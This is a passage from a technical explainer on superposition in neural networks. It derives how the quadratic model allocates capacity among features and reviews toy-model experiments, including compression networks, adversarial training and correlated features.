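Substituting the best length into the loss shows how large the effect is. A feature with capacity $C_i$ contributes

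$$\frac{2(k-1)\,v_i^2\,(1-C_i)}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}.$$

At $k = 10$, a feature of importance 1 contributes 9 to the loss with no capacity, 1.64 with half a dimension and 0 with a whole one. The first half of the dimension therefore reduces the loss by 7.36, and the second half by only 1.64. Two such features have a total loss of 3.27 if they split one dimension, compared with 9 if one of them gets all of it.

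At $k = 2$, which corresponds to two-valued features that are nonzero half the time, the contributions are 1, 0.67 and 0. The second half of the dimension removes twice as much loss as the first. Splitting the dimension between two features therefore leaves a loss of 1.33, while dropping one feature leaves a loss of 1.

### The budget argument

In the best arrangement, capacity has the same marginal value for all features that share neurons, which are those with capacities strictly between 0 and 1. If it had a higher marginal value for one of these features than for another, moving a little capacity from the second to the first would lower the loss.

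The marginal value can be lower than this for a dropped feature, whose capacity cannot fall below 0, and higher for a feature with a dimension to itself, whose capacity cannot rise above 1. These limits explain why many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1 while others have fractions in between.

Equal marginal values give the lowest loss only if returns diminish. If returns increase, a small transfer raises the marginal value for the feature that gains and lowers it for the feature that loses, so the next transfer reduces the loss even more. This continues until one of the two features reaches 0 or 1. Since the number of neurons is a whole number, every feature ends up at one of these limits, and the $D$ most important features again get one dimension each.

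The general argument requires that more capacity never increases the loss, and that each division of the budget into shares between 0 and 1 can be achieved by some set of weights. It does not depend on squares or on this definition of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second requirement for their definition. They also check that some weights have both the capacities and the lengths that minimize the quadratic loss.

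### The optimal allocation

In the quadratic model the marginal value is $2(n_i/C_i)^2$, so it is equal for all shared features exactly when they have the same ratio $n_i/C_i$. Call this ratio $\lambda$. Substituting the best length and solving for capacity gives

$$C_i = \frac{1}{k-3}\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{\lambda} - 2\right),$$

where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The value of $\lambda$ follows from the condition that the capacities add up to $D$.

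Scherlis and colleagues use $\lambda$ for two different quantities. In the general budget argument, it is a Lagrange multiplier, which equals the common marginal value. They also call the $\lambda$ in the allocation formula a Lagrange multiplier, but the derivation in their appendix shows that it is the ratio $n_i/C_i$. In terms of this ratio, the common marginal value is $2\lambda^2$.

For $k$ above 3, the formula sorts features by importance:

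| Importance | Treatment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| At most $2\lambda/(k-1)$ | Dropped | 0 |
| Between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$ | Shared | Between 0 and 1 |
| At least $\lambda$ | Dedicated dimension | 1 |

So $\lambda$ is also the importance at which a feature gets a dimension to itself. The upper limit of the shared range is $(k-1)/2$ times the lower limit. At $k = 10$, features can share if their importances differ by a factor of less than 4.5. At $k = 100$, the factor is 49.5. As $k$ falls to 3, the factor shrinks to 1 and the shared range disappears.

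A feature that shares neurons also has a shorter direction than its importance alone would give it. At the best length, $n_i < v_i$ whenever $C_i$ is below 1, so the network reproduces the true correlation at less than full strength. A feature with its own dedicated neuron has $n_i = v_i$ and causes no interference.

### Six features and three neurons

Consider six features, three neurons and $k = 10$. Five features have importance 1 and the remaining one has importance $V$. While all six share, the condition that the capacities add up to 3 gives $\lambda = 3(5+V)/11$, and the capacity of the feature with importance $V$ is

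$$C = \frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{33V}{5+V} - 2\right).$$

This is 0 at $V = 10/31$, or about 0.32, and reaches 1 at $V = 1.875$. The values in the table come from the same formulas. "Strength" is $n_i/v_i$, the fraction of the true correlation that the network reproduces.

| $V$ | Capacity of this feature | Its strength | Capacity of each other feature | Their strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
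| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1.875 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

At $V = 0.2$, the marginal value of capacity, meaning the rate at which extra capacity reduces the loss, is at most 1.6 for the unusual feature and 4.2 for the other five, so the unusual feature gets none. At $V = 3$, its marginal value is still 18 when it has a whole dimension, compared with 7.0 for the others, but it cannot use more than one dimension. Beyond $V = 1.875$, making the feature more important no longer affects the other five.

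A slightly wrong allocation may raise the loss only a little. At $V = 1.5$ the lowest possible loss is 10.99. Giving the unusual feature its own dimension raises the loss only to 11.25, and giving all six features equal capacity raises it to 11.86.

The thresholds depend on kurtosis as follows:

| Kurtosis $k$ | Dropped up to $V$ = | Dedicated from $V$ = |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
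| 10 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 2.49 |

As features become rarer, there is less benefit to dropping any of them, and the lower threshold falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. The upper threshold levels off at 2.5. For very large $k$, capacity is almost proportional to importance, so a feature fills one of the three dimensions when it has a third of the total importance, which is at $V = 2.5$ when the five other features each have importance 1.

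Scherlis and colleagues plot the best capacity against both importance and sparsity, and call the result a phase diagram. When $k$ is below 3, the capacity of the unusual feature jumps from 0 to 1 as $V$ crosses 1. The jump ends at $k = 3$, $V = 1$, where every division of the three dimensions has the same loss. Above $k = 3$, capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 through a region of sharing that widens as the features become sparser. Phase diagrams in physics can have the same shape, with a line of abrupt change that ends at a critical point.

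### Small blocks and large blocks

A feature with a capacity of one half may share one dimension with a single other feature or overlap slightly with hundreds, so this capacity alone doesn't determine which features overlap with it.

Scherlis and colleagues call a weight matrix efficient if its capacities add up to $D$, and they prove that every efficient matrix divides the features into blocks, with directions in different blocks perpendicular to each other. Each block occupies a whole number of dimensions, and its capacities add up to that number. Within a block, the vectors $w_i$ form a tight frame, which means that their squared components along any unit vector in the block's subspace add up to the same total. Three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, are an example.

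The blocks follow from the proof of the budget limit. The total reaches $D$ only if each column of $W^TW$ is a multiple of the projection of its axis. For feature $i$ this multiple is $n_i/C_i$, the ratio of its squared length to its capacity. The entry $w_i \cdot w_j$ is therefore $P_{ij}n_i/C_i$, where $P_{ij}$ is an entry of the projection matrix, and by symmetry it is also $P_{ij}n_j/C_j$. If the two ratios differ, these expressions can be equal only if $P_{ij}$ is zero, which makes the directions perpendicular. Two features can therefore overlap only if they have the same ratio.

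Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, find the same structure by studying the eigenvalues of $WW^T$. They illustrate it with five imagined features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it, so reading "heads" or "tails" picks up nothing from the other three features. The features in the triangle have a capacity of 2/3 each and those in the pair have 1/2 each, for a total of 3.

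The theorem applies only if a network uses the whole budget. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small ReLU networks on the compression task of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. Across this range, the capacities added up to about the number of dimensions, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. On other tasks, networks can leave much of the budget unused. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports an average total capacity of only 1.9 for networks with eight neurons on a task with 12 literals, the basic terms of a logical formula. With 128 literals, the total was 7.7.

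Block size affects interpretability because the neuron axes can line up with small blocks, so that each neuron responds to only a few features, while in one large block each neuron generally responds to many. Elhage and colleagues found mostly small blocks in their compression networks when features were equally important. Scherlis and colleagues found one large block in the quadratic model, apart from the dropped and dedicated features.

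They attribute this to the different restrictions each arrangement imposes. One large block allows any division of capacity but forces squared length to be proportional to capacity. Small blocks can each have their own scale, but the capacities in each must add up to a whole number. The quadratic loss already makes squared length proportional to capacity for all shared features, so separate scales have no benefit there, though they do seem to help in the compression task.

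This explains why the quadratic model does not need small blocks, though it sometimes allows them. The loss depends on the weights only through capacities and lengths. With six equally important features, three neurons and $k = 10$, the loss is 9.82 whether all six directions form one block or split into three pairs with one neuron each. The tie usually breaks when importances differ. At $V = 1.5$, one capacity is 0.80 and the other five are 0.44. No smaller group of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so all six features must share one block.

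*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) gives a more general reason for the difference. Splitting the layer into small perpendicular subspaces, an arrangement geometers call a tegum product, makes most pairs of directions exactly perpendicular but packs the remaining pairs closer together, while using one large subspace makes nearly every pair overlap slightly. Which arrangement has the lower loss depends on how steeply the penalty grows with the overlap.

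If the penalty is proportional to some power of the overlap, a low power favors many small subspaces because the number of overlapping pairs matters most, while a high power favors one large subspace because the worst overlaps dominate. In Jermyn's numerical estimate for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, the switch happens at a power slightly above 2. The estimate relies on an approximate bound for packing nearly perpendicular vectors, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The quadratic model penalizes the square of each overlap, so it is close to the threshold, which is consistent with the tie between three pairs and one block.

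### Overlapping directions and individual neurons

The quadratic model's output stays the same when all the feature directions rotate together, so its loss does not depend on how they are oriented relative to the neuron axes. In many other networks, the nonlinear function on each neuron makes the neuron axes special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a "privileged basis".

Even two dedicated features can produce polysemantic neurons. Suppose one neuron receives $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other receives $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both respond to both features, but the output is

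$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2} = x_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

The cross-terms cancel, and the network has no hallucinated correlation. So the tradeoff between true and hallucinated correlations explains why directions overlap, but not which neurons carry them.

Shared features make neurons polysemantic in every orientation. Suppose all the directions form one balanced block, and one neuron responds only to feature $i$. The rows of $W$ in a balanced block are perpendicular, and they stay perpendicular after any rotation. This neuron's row has a single nonzero entry, in column $i$, so every other row must have a zero in that column. Then $w_i$ lies along this neuron's axis and no other feature has a component along it, so $w_i$ is perpendicular to all the other directions. Feature $i$ would have a capacity of 1 and would not be a shared feature.

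Some orientations still spread features more widely than others. With three pairs on three neurons, the axes can line up so that each neuron responds to only two features. In the large block at $V = 1.5$, a neuron axis can generally be perpendicular to at most two of the six directions, so each neuron responds to at least four features. A neuron could respond to fewer only if three or more directions lay in one plane. For $N$ features in general position in one block of $D$ dimensions, each neuron responds to at least $N - D + 1$ features. In a block of 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, every neuron would respond to at least 501 features, though some responses could be weak.

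### Capacity beyond the quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues also consider defining capacity as $P_{ii}$, the upper limit in the proof of the budget. By that definition, every full-rank weight matrix uses the whole budget, even if its directions are badly balanced. The two definitions agree at the lowest loss of the quadratic model, so the allocation stays the same, but they can differ in other networks. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which is more useful in realistic models.

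A larger gap in the theory is that the team has no general technique for defining capacity across architectures and loss functions, as they acknowledged in an online discussion of the work. This limits how the budget argument can be used. Increasing returns would favor monosemantic neurons, so one might try to produce them by adding a penalty during training, but without a general definition of capacity it is unclear what that penalty should be. Calculating marginal values also requires knowing the features, and nobody knows the features of a trained language model.

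Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities discussed as capacity in the literature, including the number of features per dimension and the number of messages a layer can keep distinct. They stress that $C_i$ describes only the geometry of the weights. A high value does not guarantee that a particular decoder can recover the feature, or that later layers use it.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) attempts to measure sharing without knowing the features in advance. It estimates features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely activity is distributed over those features, to calculate how many neurons could carry the same activity without interference. In its hypothetical example, a network with 1,000 interpretable features needs 50 such neurons, because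 most of the features are rarely active. This number depends on how often and how strongly features are active, whereas $C_i$ depends only on the weights. The number also cannot replace $C_i$ in the allocation formula, which requires each feature's importance and the error its overlaps cause.

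## Experiments with independent synthetic features

Researchers can train small networks on synthetic features to check whether gradient descent reaches the capacities the allocation formula gives, and whether the same pattern appears when neurons do not square their inputs.

### Measured phase diagrams

Scherlis and colleagues measured the capacity of one unusual feature in networks with six features and three neurons, varying that feature's importance and the sparsity of all six. The measurements resemble the calculated phase diagram, with an abrupt jump in capacity at mild sparsity and a gradual rise at higher sparsity.

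The paper shows the two maps side by side but gives no numerical measure of how much they differ, so the comparison is better evidence for the layout of the regions than for the exact position of their boundaries.

The team then replaced the square with a ReLU or a GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, in both the network and the target. A ReLU network, for example, had to reproduce a weighted sum of ReLUs. The map kept its general shape, which the derivation for quadratic neurons does not guarantee.

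The maps also looked similar with five neurons instead of three, which agrees with the formula. At $k = 10$, the unusual feature shares neurons when its importance is between 0.32 and 1.88 with three neurons, and between 0.22 and 1.18 with five. Both limits fall because dimensions are less scarce, but the upper limit is still five to six times the lower one.

### A network that stores its features

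The compression network of Elhage and colleagues has a different task. Each of its $N$ features is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into $D$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover all of them with the same weights:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

Here $b$ contains one constant for each feature. The loss is the average of $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The compressed layer is linear, and the nonlinear function comes after the features have been unpacked.

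In one experiment, the team trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A comparison network without the ReLU gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, at any sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense. As they became sparser, it represented more than five, at first by giving pairs of less important features opposite directions. At high sparsity, even the most important features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

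### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - |w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit and the second interference. These sums correspond to the true and hallucinated parts of the quadratic model's loss. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ overlap, output $j$ varies with $x_i$, although its target is $x_j$ alone. This is also a hallucinated correlation, but with a single feature instead of a product of two.

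With all importances equal to 1, this expression is exactly half the quadratic model's loss at $k = 3$, the kurtosis at which sharing has no advantage. Unlike in the quadratic model, sparsity does not affect the balance here. An overlap disturbs output $j$ whenever feature $i$ is active, even if feature $j$ is zero, so interference becomes rarer only as fast as the features do. A cross-term in the quadratic model needs two active features, so it becomes rare much faster.

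The ReLU gives the compression network a similar advantage. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active feature have just one. If that feature has the value 1, the loss summed over the possible features is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

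When two features have a negative overlap, the ReLU turns the unwanted negative output into zero, so two features in opposite directions interfere only when both are active.

A negative constant $b_j$ can remove small positive overlaps as well, but it distorts the feature's own output. If five directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, neighboring directions have an overlap of 0.31. To cancel this interference completely and still return 1 for a feature of value 1, the network needs a squared length of about 1.45 and a constant of about −0.45. It would then return only 0.28 for a feature of value 0.5. The trained networks with pentagons used only a slight negative constant, which left some interference.

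The following table compares the terms.

| | Quadratic model | Compression without ReLU | Compression with ReLU, one active feature of value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in feature $i$'s own relation | $(k-1)(\lvert w_i\rvert^2 - v_i)^2$ | $I_i(1-\lvert w_i\rvert^2)^2$ | $I_i(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lvert w_i\rvert^2+b_i))^2$ |
| Error from an overlap | $2(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ | $I_j(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ | $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j+b_j)^2$ |
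| Role of importance | Sets the strength to reproduce | Weights the error | Weights the error |
| Does a negative overlap cost anything? | Yes | Yes | No |

The earlier example of storing two features as $x_1 - x_2$, now with values spread between 0 and 1, shows how much the ReLU helps. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. With equal importances, the average loss is $p^2/3$. If the network instead stores one feature and outputs a constant for the other, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 without it.

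Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability $p$ from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point and discarded the one with the highest loss before averaging. Both the trained networks and the calculated losses showed abrupt changes between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and dedicating it to one feature.

### Why capacity sticks at one half

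With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a small block with a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposed pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Scherlis and colleagues also trained the compression network, with six features in three dimensions, and found a large region where the unusual feature's capacity was close to 1/2, whereas in their own model it passed smoothly through 1/2.

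Much of the difference comes from how importance enters each model. In the quadratic model, a more important feature needs a longer direction, and its capacity grows with its length. In the compression network, every feature has the same target strength, 1, and importance only sets the weight of its error in the loss. Two opposed features both need a length of about 1 even if one is several times as important as the other, so each has a capacity of $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The capacities stay at $1/2$ as the difference in importance grows, until a different arrangement has a lower loss.

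In the two-feature calculation at $p = 0.1$, the opposed pair is best as long as neither feature is more than 17.5 times as important as the other. For the quadratic model with one neuron and values spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis at the same sparsity is 18 and the limit on the importance ratio is 8.5. Within that range, any change in relative importance changes the capacities. The compression network's features are never negative, so the distributions differ, but the measured maps differ in the same direction as these limits. Scherlis and colleagues found a narrower region of sharing in their model.

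With six features in three dimensions, the compression network kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with five dimensions, probably because five dimensions can hold six features with only one opposed pair, which can consist of two less important features. Three dimensions can hold six features as opposed pairs only if every feature has a partner, including the important one.

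Small blocks have another advantage in the compression network, because a feature with one opposed partner receives interference only from that partner, while a feature with many partners can receive it from several at once. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why features separate into small groups.

Training doesn't always find the best arrangement of features. With five features, two dimensions and $p = 0.05$, the lowest-loss arrangement was a pentagon. Making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others changed the best arrangement to two opposed pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Gradient descent had trouble moving between these arrangements and often stopped at the worse one. The team therefore trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Their geometric results describe the best of several runs, and a network trained once may have a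 less efficient arrangement.

### How much a nonlinear readout can gain

Small experiments don't establish how the benefit of sharing grows with the size of the layer. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a version of the compression network that has an odd power, $t^m$, in place of the ReLU and no constants. The bounds apply to more than $D^m$ features, all equally important and symmetric around zero.

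With perpendicular directions in $D$ dimensions, the best weights reduce the loss by an amount of order $pD$ compared with a network that always outputs zero, since the network can recover $D$ features and each is active a fraction $p$ of the time. A linear readout cannot exceed this order even with overlapping directions. With an odd power $m$ of 3 or more, overlapping directions achieve a reduction of order $pD^m$ when $p$ is at most $D^{-m}$. For cubes and ten dimensions, the reduction is $1{,}000p$ instead of $10p$, apart from constant factors, if each feature is active on at most about one input in a thousand.

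Cubing filters interference because it leaves a feature's own signal of 1 unchanged but shrinks an interference signal of 0.1 to 0.001, whatever its sign. The proof uses $D^m$ directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{D}$. Raising such an overlap to the power $m$ and squaring the result gives a squared error of order $D^{-m}$ per output, so an active feature can disturb all $D^m$ outputs and still add only a bounded amount of squared error.

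At $p = D^{-m}$, one of these $D^m$ features is active on average. When features are more common than this, the upper and lower bounds on the benefit move apart, so its true size is unknown. Simulations with cubes, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions gave a reduction proportional to $p$ when features were very sparse, as the theory predicts. The results at higher densities were inconclusive.

The bounds apply to the best possible weights. The proof uses directions from an elaborate finite-field construction, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to find anything so structured. The gap between the best weights and the trained weights could therefore be larger in wide layers than in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues.

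### Training against small disturbances

Another way to test the tradeoff is to make interference more harmful. Adversarial training does this by including inputs altered slightly to raise the network's loss. These alterations can affect inactive features too, so overlapping directions can cause errors even when no two features are active together, and sparsity gives less protection against interference.

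Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported that adversarial training reduces superposition. To find out which features disappear, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained compression networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mix of clean and altered inputs. At four sparsity levels, with features active on 10% to 22% of inputs, these networks dropped more features than networks trained only on clean inputs.

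He multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. Standard training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

This result fits the tradeoff, but the experiment's design largely determines which features the network drops. Because the loss uses squared errors, losing a weak feature increases it only 1/900 as much as losing a strong one that is active equally often. The alterations are also large relative to weak features, which never exceed 0.2, while the procedure allows a total change of about 0.9 per input when features are active on 10% of inputs. The experiment shows that adversarial training can eliminate weak features that would otherwise share dimensions, but it cannot separate the effect of a feature's robustness from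 that of its size.

Elimadi also reports higher average interference for the dropped features, but the printed formula uses $WW^T$, which compares the 20 dimensions with one another instead of comparing the 100 features. It is therefore unclear what the averages measure.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Computing features takes more neurons than storing them. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. But Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of inputs, computing $M$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ neurons. For a million features, this is a few thousand neurons, ignoring a constant factor.

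What counts as an error also depends on what the network is trained to compute. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the logical AND of every pair of sparse inputs. When inputs are 0 or 1, the AND of $x_i$ and $x_j$ is their product $x_ix_j$, so a term that would be a hallucinated correlation in the quadratic model is the correct answer in this task.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a different toy model, called compressed computation, in which a network seemed to learn more functions than it had neurons. The model has 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and 50 ReLU neurons, and it must output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A direct connection carries the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLU terms.

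The obvious solution computes 50 ReLUs exactly and ignores the other 50. An ignored ReLU adds an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features similarly. The lower error looked like the benefit of sharing neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the improvement to the direct connection. The model first places the inputs in a space of 1,000 dimensions, using random directions that are not quite perpendicular. The direct connection therefore carries a little of every input into every output, and the neurons have to correct for this. Their task is equivalent to fitting labels of the form

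$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}x_j,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the unintended mixing.

Replacing $M$ with random numbers produced similar results. Removing $M$ eliminated the advantage over the obvious solution on sparse inputs. As the mixing grew from zero, the best loss at first fell almost linearly. To check whether the mixing only helped training get started, the researchers trained a network with it and then continued training on clean labels. The loss immediately rose to or above that of the obvious solution. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions where $M$ has positive eigenvalues.

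The network was fitting a true correlation, not a hallucinated one, when its output varied with other inputs, because its labels depended on those inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* does not fully explain how the trained weights work, which is one reason for the "probably" in its title.

Very sparse inputs cannot make sharing neurons worthwhile on the clean task. Suppose only one input is active and it is positive. Because the neurons have no constant terms, the outputs are proportional to that input. Listing the outputs for each of the 100 possible inputs gives a matrix of rank at most 50, while the correct matrix is the identity. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between the two matrices add up to at least 50, which is the error from ignoring 50 features. With separate outputs and no final ReLU, interference reaches the inactive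 features' outputs directly, as it does in linear compression.

This limit applies to squared error. If training penalizes the fourth power of the error, networks of the same size share neurons on the clean task. They reproduce all 100 functions about equally well, and each input strongly feeds five to seven of the 50 neurons. The fourth power penalizes the large error from an ignored feature more heavily than many small errors from interference. In the quadratic model with three features, by contrast, sharing caused the largest errors because all the cross-terms went into one output. A steeper penalty can therefore favor or discourage sharing, depending on the task.

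### Choices that determine the result

The experimenter chooses a synthetic feature's sparsity and importance, which determine where it falls on the phase diagram. Elhage and colleagues assume sparse features because most real features seem rare, but that does not establish how sparse any particular feature is. They usually gave every feature in a network the same sparsity, and they chose the importances of 0.7, 0.49 and so on for convenience.

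Small errors in these numbers can change the prediction. In the quadratic model with six features and three neurons, a feature half as important as the other five shares neurons at $k = 10$ but gets no capacity at $k = 5$. For two-valued features, these values of $k$ correspond to being active on 10% and 20% of inputs. Synthetic experiments can show what a network does on either side of such a boundary, but not which side a language model's features are on. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

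An experimenter who knows the inputs may still not know every relation in the labels, as happened with the unintended mixing in the compressed computation model. These experiments also draw the features independently, so they cannot show what happens when two features that share neurons tend to occur together.

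## When features are related: shared neurons that fit something real

In the quadratic model, every overlap between two feature directions is an error. This follows from the assumptions that the target contains only squares and that the features are independent. If the target also depends on products of features, or if some features tend to occur together, an overlap can fit a real relation in the data.

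### Real products in the target

Keep the features independent, but let the target contain products as well as squares:

$$y = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_ix_j,$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Scherlis and colleagues derive their loss from the difference between the network's matrix and the target's, so the same steps give

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i \big(|w_i|^2 - A_{ii}\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}\big(w_i \cdot w_j - A_{ij}\big)^2.$$

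The target's covariance with $x_ix_j$ is now $2A_{ij}$ instead of zero, and the output's covariance with it is still $2(w_i \cdot w_j)$. If $A_{ij}$ is not zero, making $w_i$ and $w_j$ perpendicular leaves out a true correlation. The overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is an error only to the extent that it differs from $A_{ij}$.

Take $k = 10$, a single neuron and the target

$$y = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_3.$$

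Scherlis and colleagues don't work through a target of this kind. The losses in the table are calculated from the formula above.

| Neuron's output | True cross-terms it fits | Cross-terms it invents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | None | None | 26 |
| $(x_1+x_2)^2$ | $2x_1x_2$ | None | 13 |
| $(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2$ | $2x_1x_2$ and $2x_1x_3$ | $2x_2x_3$ | 4 |

The neuron that responds to all three features has the lowest loss, although it is the only one of the three neurons that produces a hallucinated correlation. To produce both $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$, it needs nonzero weights on all three features, and those weights necessarily produce $x_2x_3$ as well.

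If the target were only the three squares, the same weights would produce three false cross-terms and a loss of 12. Here two of the cross-terms match real products in the target, so the loss is only 4. Adjusting the weights to about 1.02 on $x_1$ and 0.91 on the other two features lowers the loss to 3.33. This weakens the false product but fits the true relations somewhat less well.

Whether a product counts as a cross-term also depends on the choice of features. Scherlis and colleagues note in a footnote that rewriting the inputs along the principal axes of $A$ always leaves a target with only squares. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^2$ equals $2z^2$ if $z = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A neuron that computes this square responds to two features if the features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, but to only one if $z$ is itself a feature.

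The drawback of the new description is that its coordinates, $z$ and $u = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, are uncorrelated but not independent. When $x_1$ alone is active, both are nonzero. At $k = 10$, the mean of $z^2u^2$ is 4.5, but it would be 1 if they were independent. The loss formula therefore fails in the new coordinates, except when $k = 3$ and the inputs are normally distributed. If the data consist of two independent parts, this failure is a reason to keep calling those parts the features.

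### Features that are active on the same inputs

If the target is again made of squares but the inputs are related, the loss formula no longer applies, and the balance between sharing neurons and dropping features can reverse.

The two-valued features in the earlier pair are always active together, with independent signs. Suppose each is active on a tenth of inputs and the target is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The two squares are equal on every input, so a neuron that receives only $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$ outputs $2x_1^2$, which equals the target. A neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2$ has an error of $2x_1x_2$, which is ±20 on a tenth of inputs, for a loss of 40. When the same features were independent, sharing a neuron had a loss of 4 and dropping a feature had a loss of 9.

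Elhage and colleagues studied related features in their compression network. In a correlated set, all features are active on the same inputs, but their values are drawn independently between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time.

The table gives the total squared error for three simple choices of weights when two features share one dimension and each is active on a tenth of inputs.

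| Arrangement | Never active together | Independent | Always active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| One stored, a constant for the other | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Same direction, each output the average of both | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

Representing two features as opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so it causes none for features that exclude each other. It is the worst choice for features that always occur together, and for these it is better to store the average. The average preserves the fact that both are active and roughly how strong they are, but not how they differ.

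The trained networks behaved accordingly. With two anticorrelated pairs and two dimensions, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions. With two correlated pairs, the members of each pair were perpendicular. Three correlated pairs don't fit that way in two dimensions, and the network arranged the six features as a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. It does not arrange six independent features this way.

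Elhage and colleagues describe three ways a network represents correlated features, depending on how much space it has. With enough space, it makes them perpendicular. With less, it puts them close together, so that the interference between them is positive. With even less, it merges them into their principal component, the combination of the features that varies most. For a pair $a$ and $b$, that is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the network loses the difference between them.

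Fewer pairs merge when features are rarer. In runs with three correlated pairs and two dimensions, no pair merged when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged between about 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. Above that range, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that compresses data by keeping only the components that vary most.

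The preference for perpendicular directions also appeared in a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between features from different sets. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that real networks do the same. If so, the features active on a particular kind of input might barely interfere, even though the layer as a whole is in superposition.

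These results complicate one way of detecting polysemantic neurons, which is to train several networks and treat any combination that recurs as a single feature. This method relies on networks grouping features at random. Correlations influence the grouping, so different networks trained on the same data may mix the same features.

### A circle of twelve features

In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, features in the same set always occur together, and features in different sets are independent. In real text, relations between features are usually graded. Prieto and colleagues started with an artificial example of graded relations, with 12 features arranged in a circle like the months of a year. Each input has a randomly chosen position on the circle, and features near that position are more likely to be active, so neighboring features often occur together while opposite ones rarely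 do.

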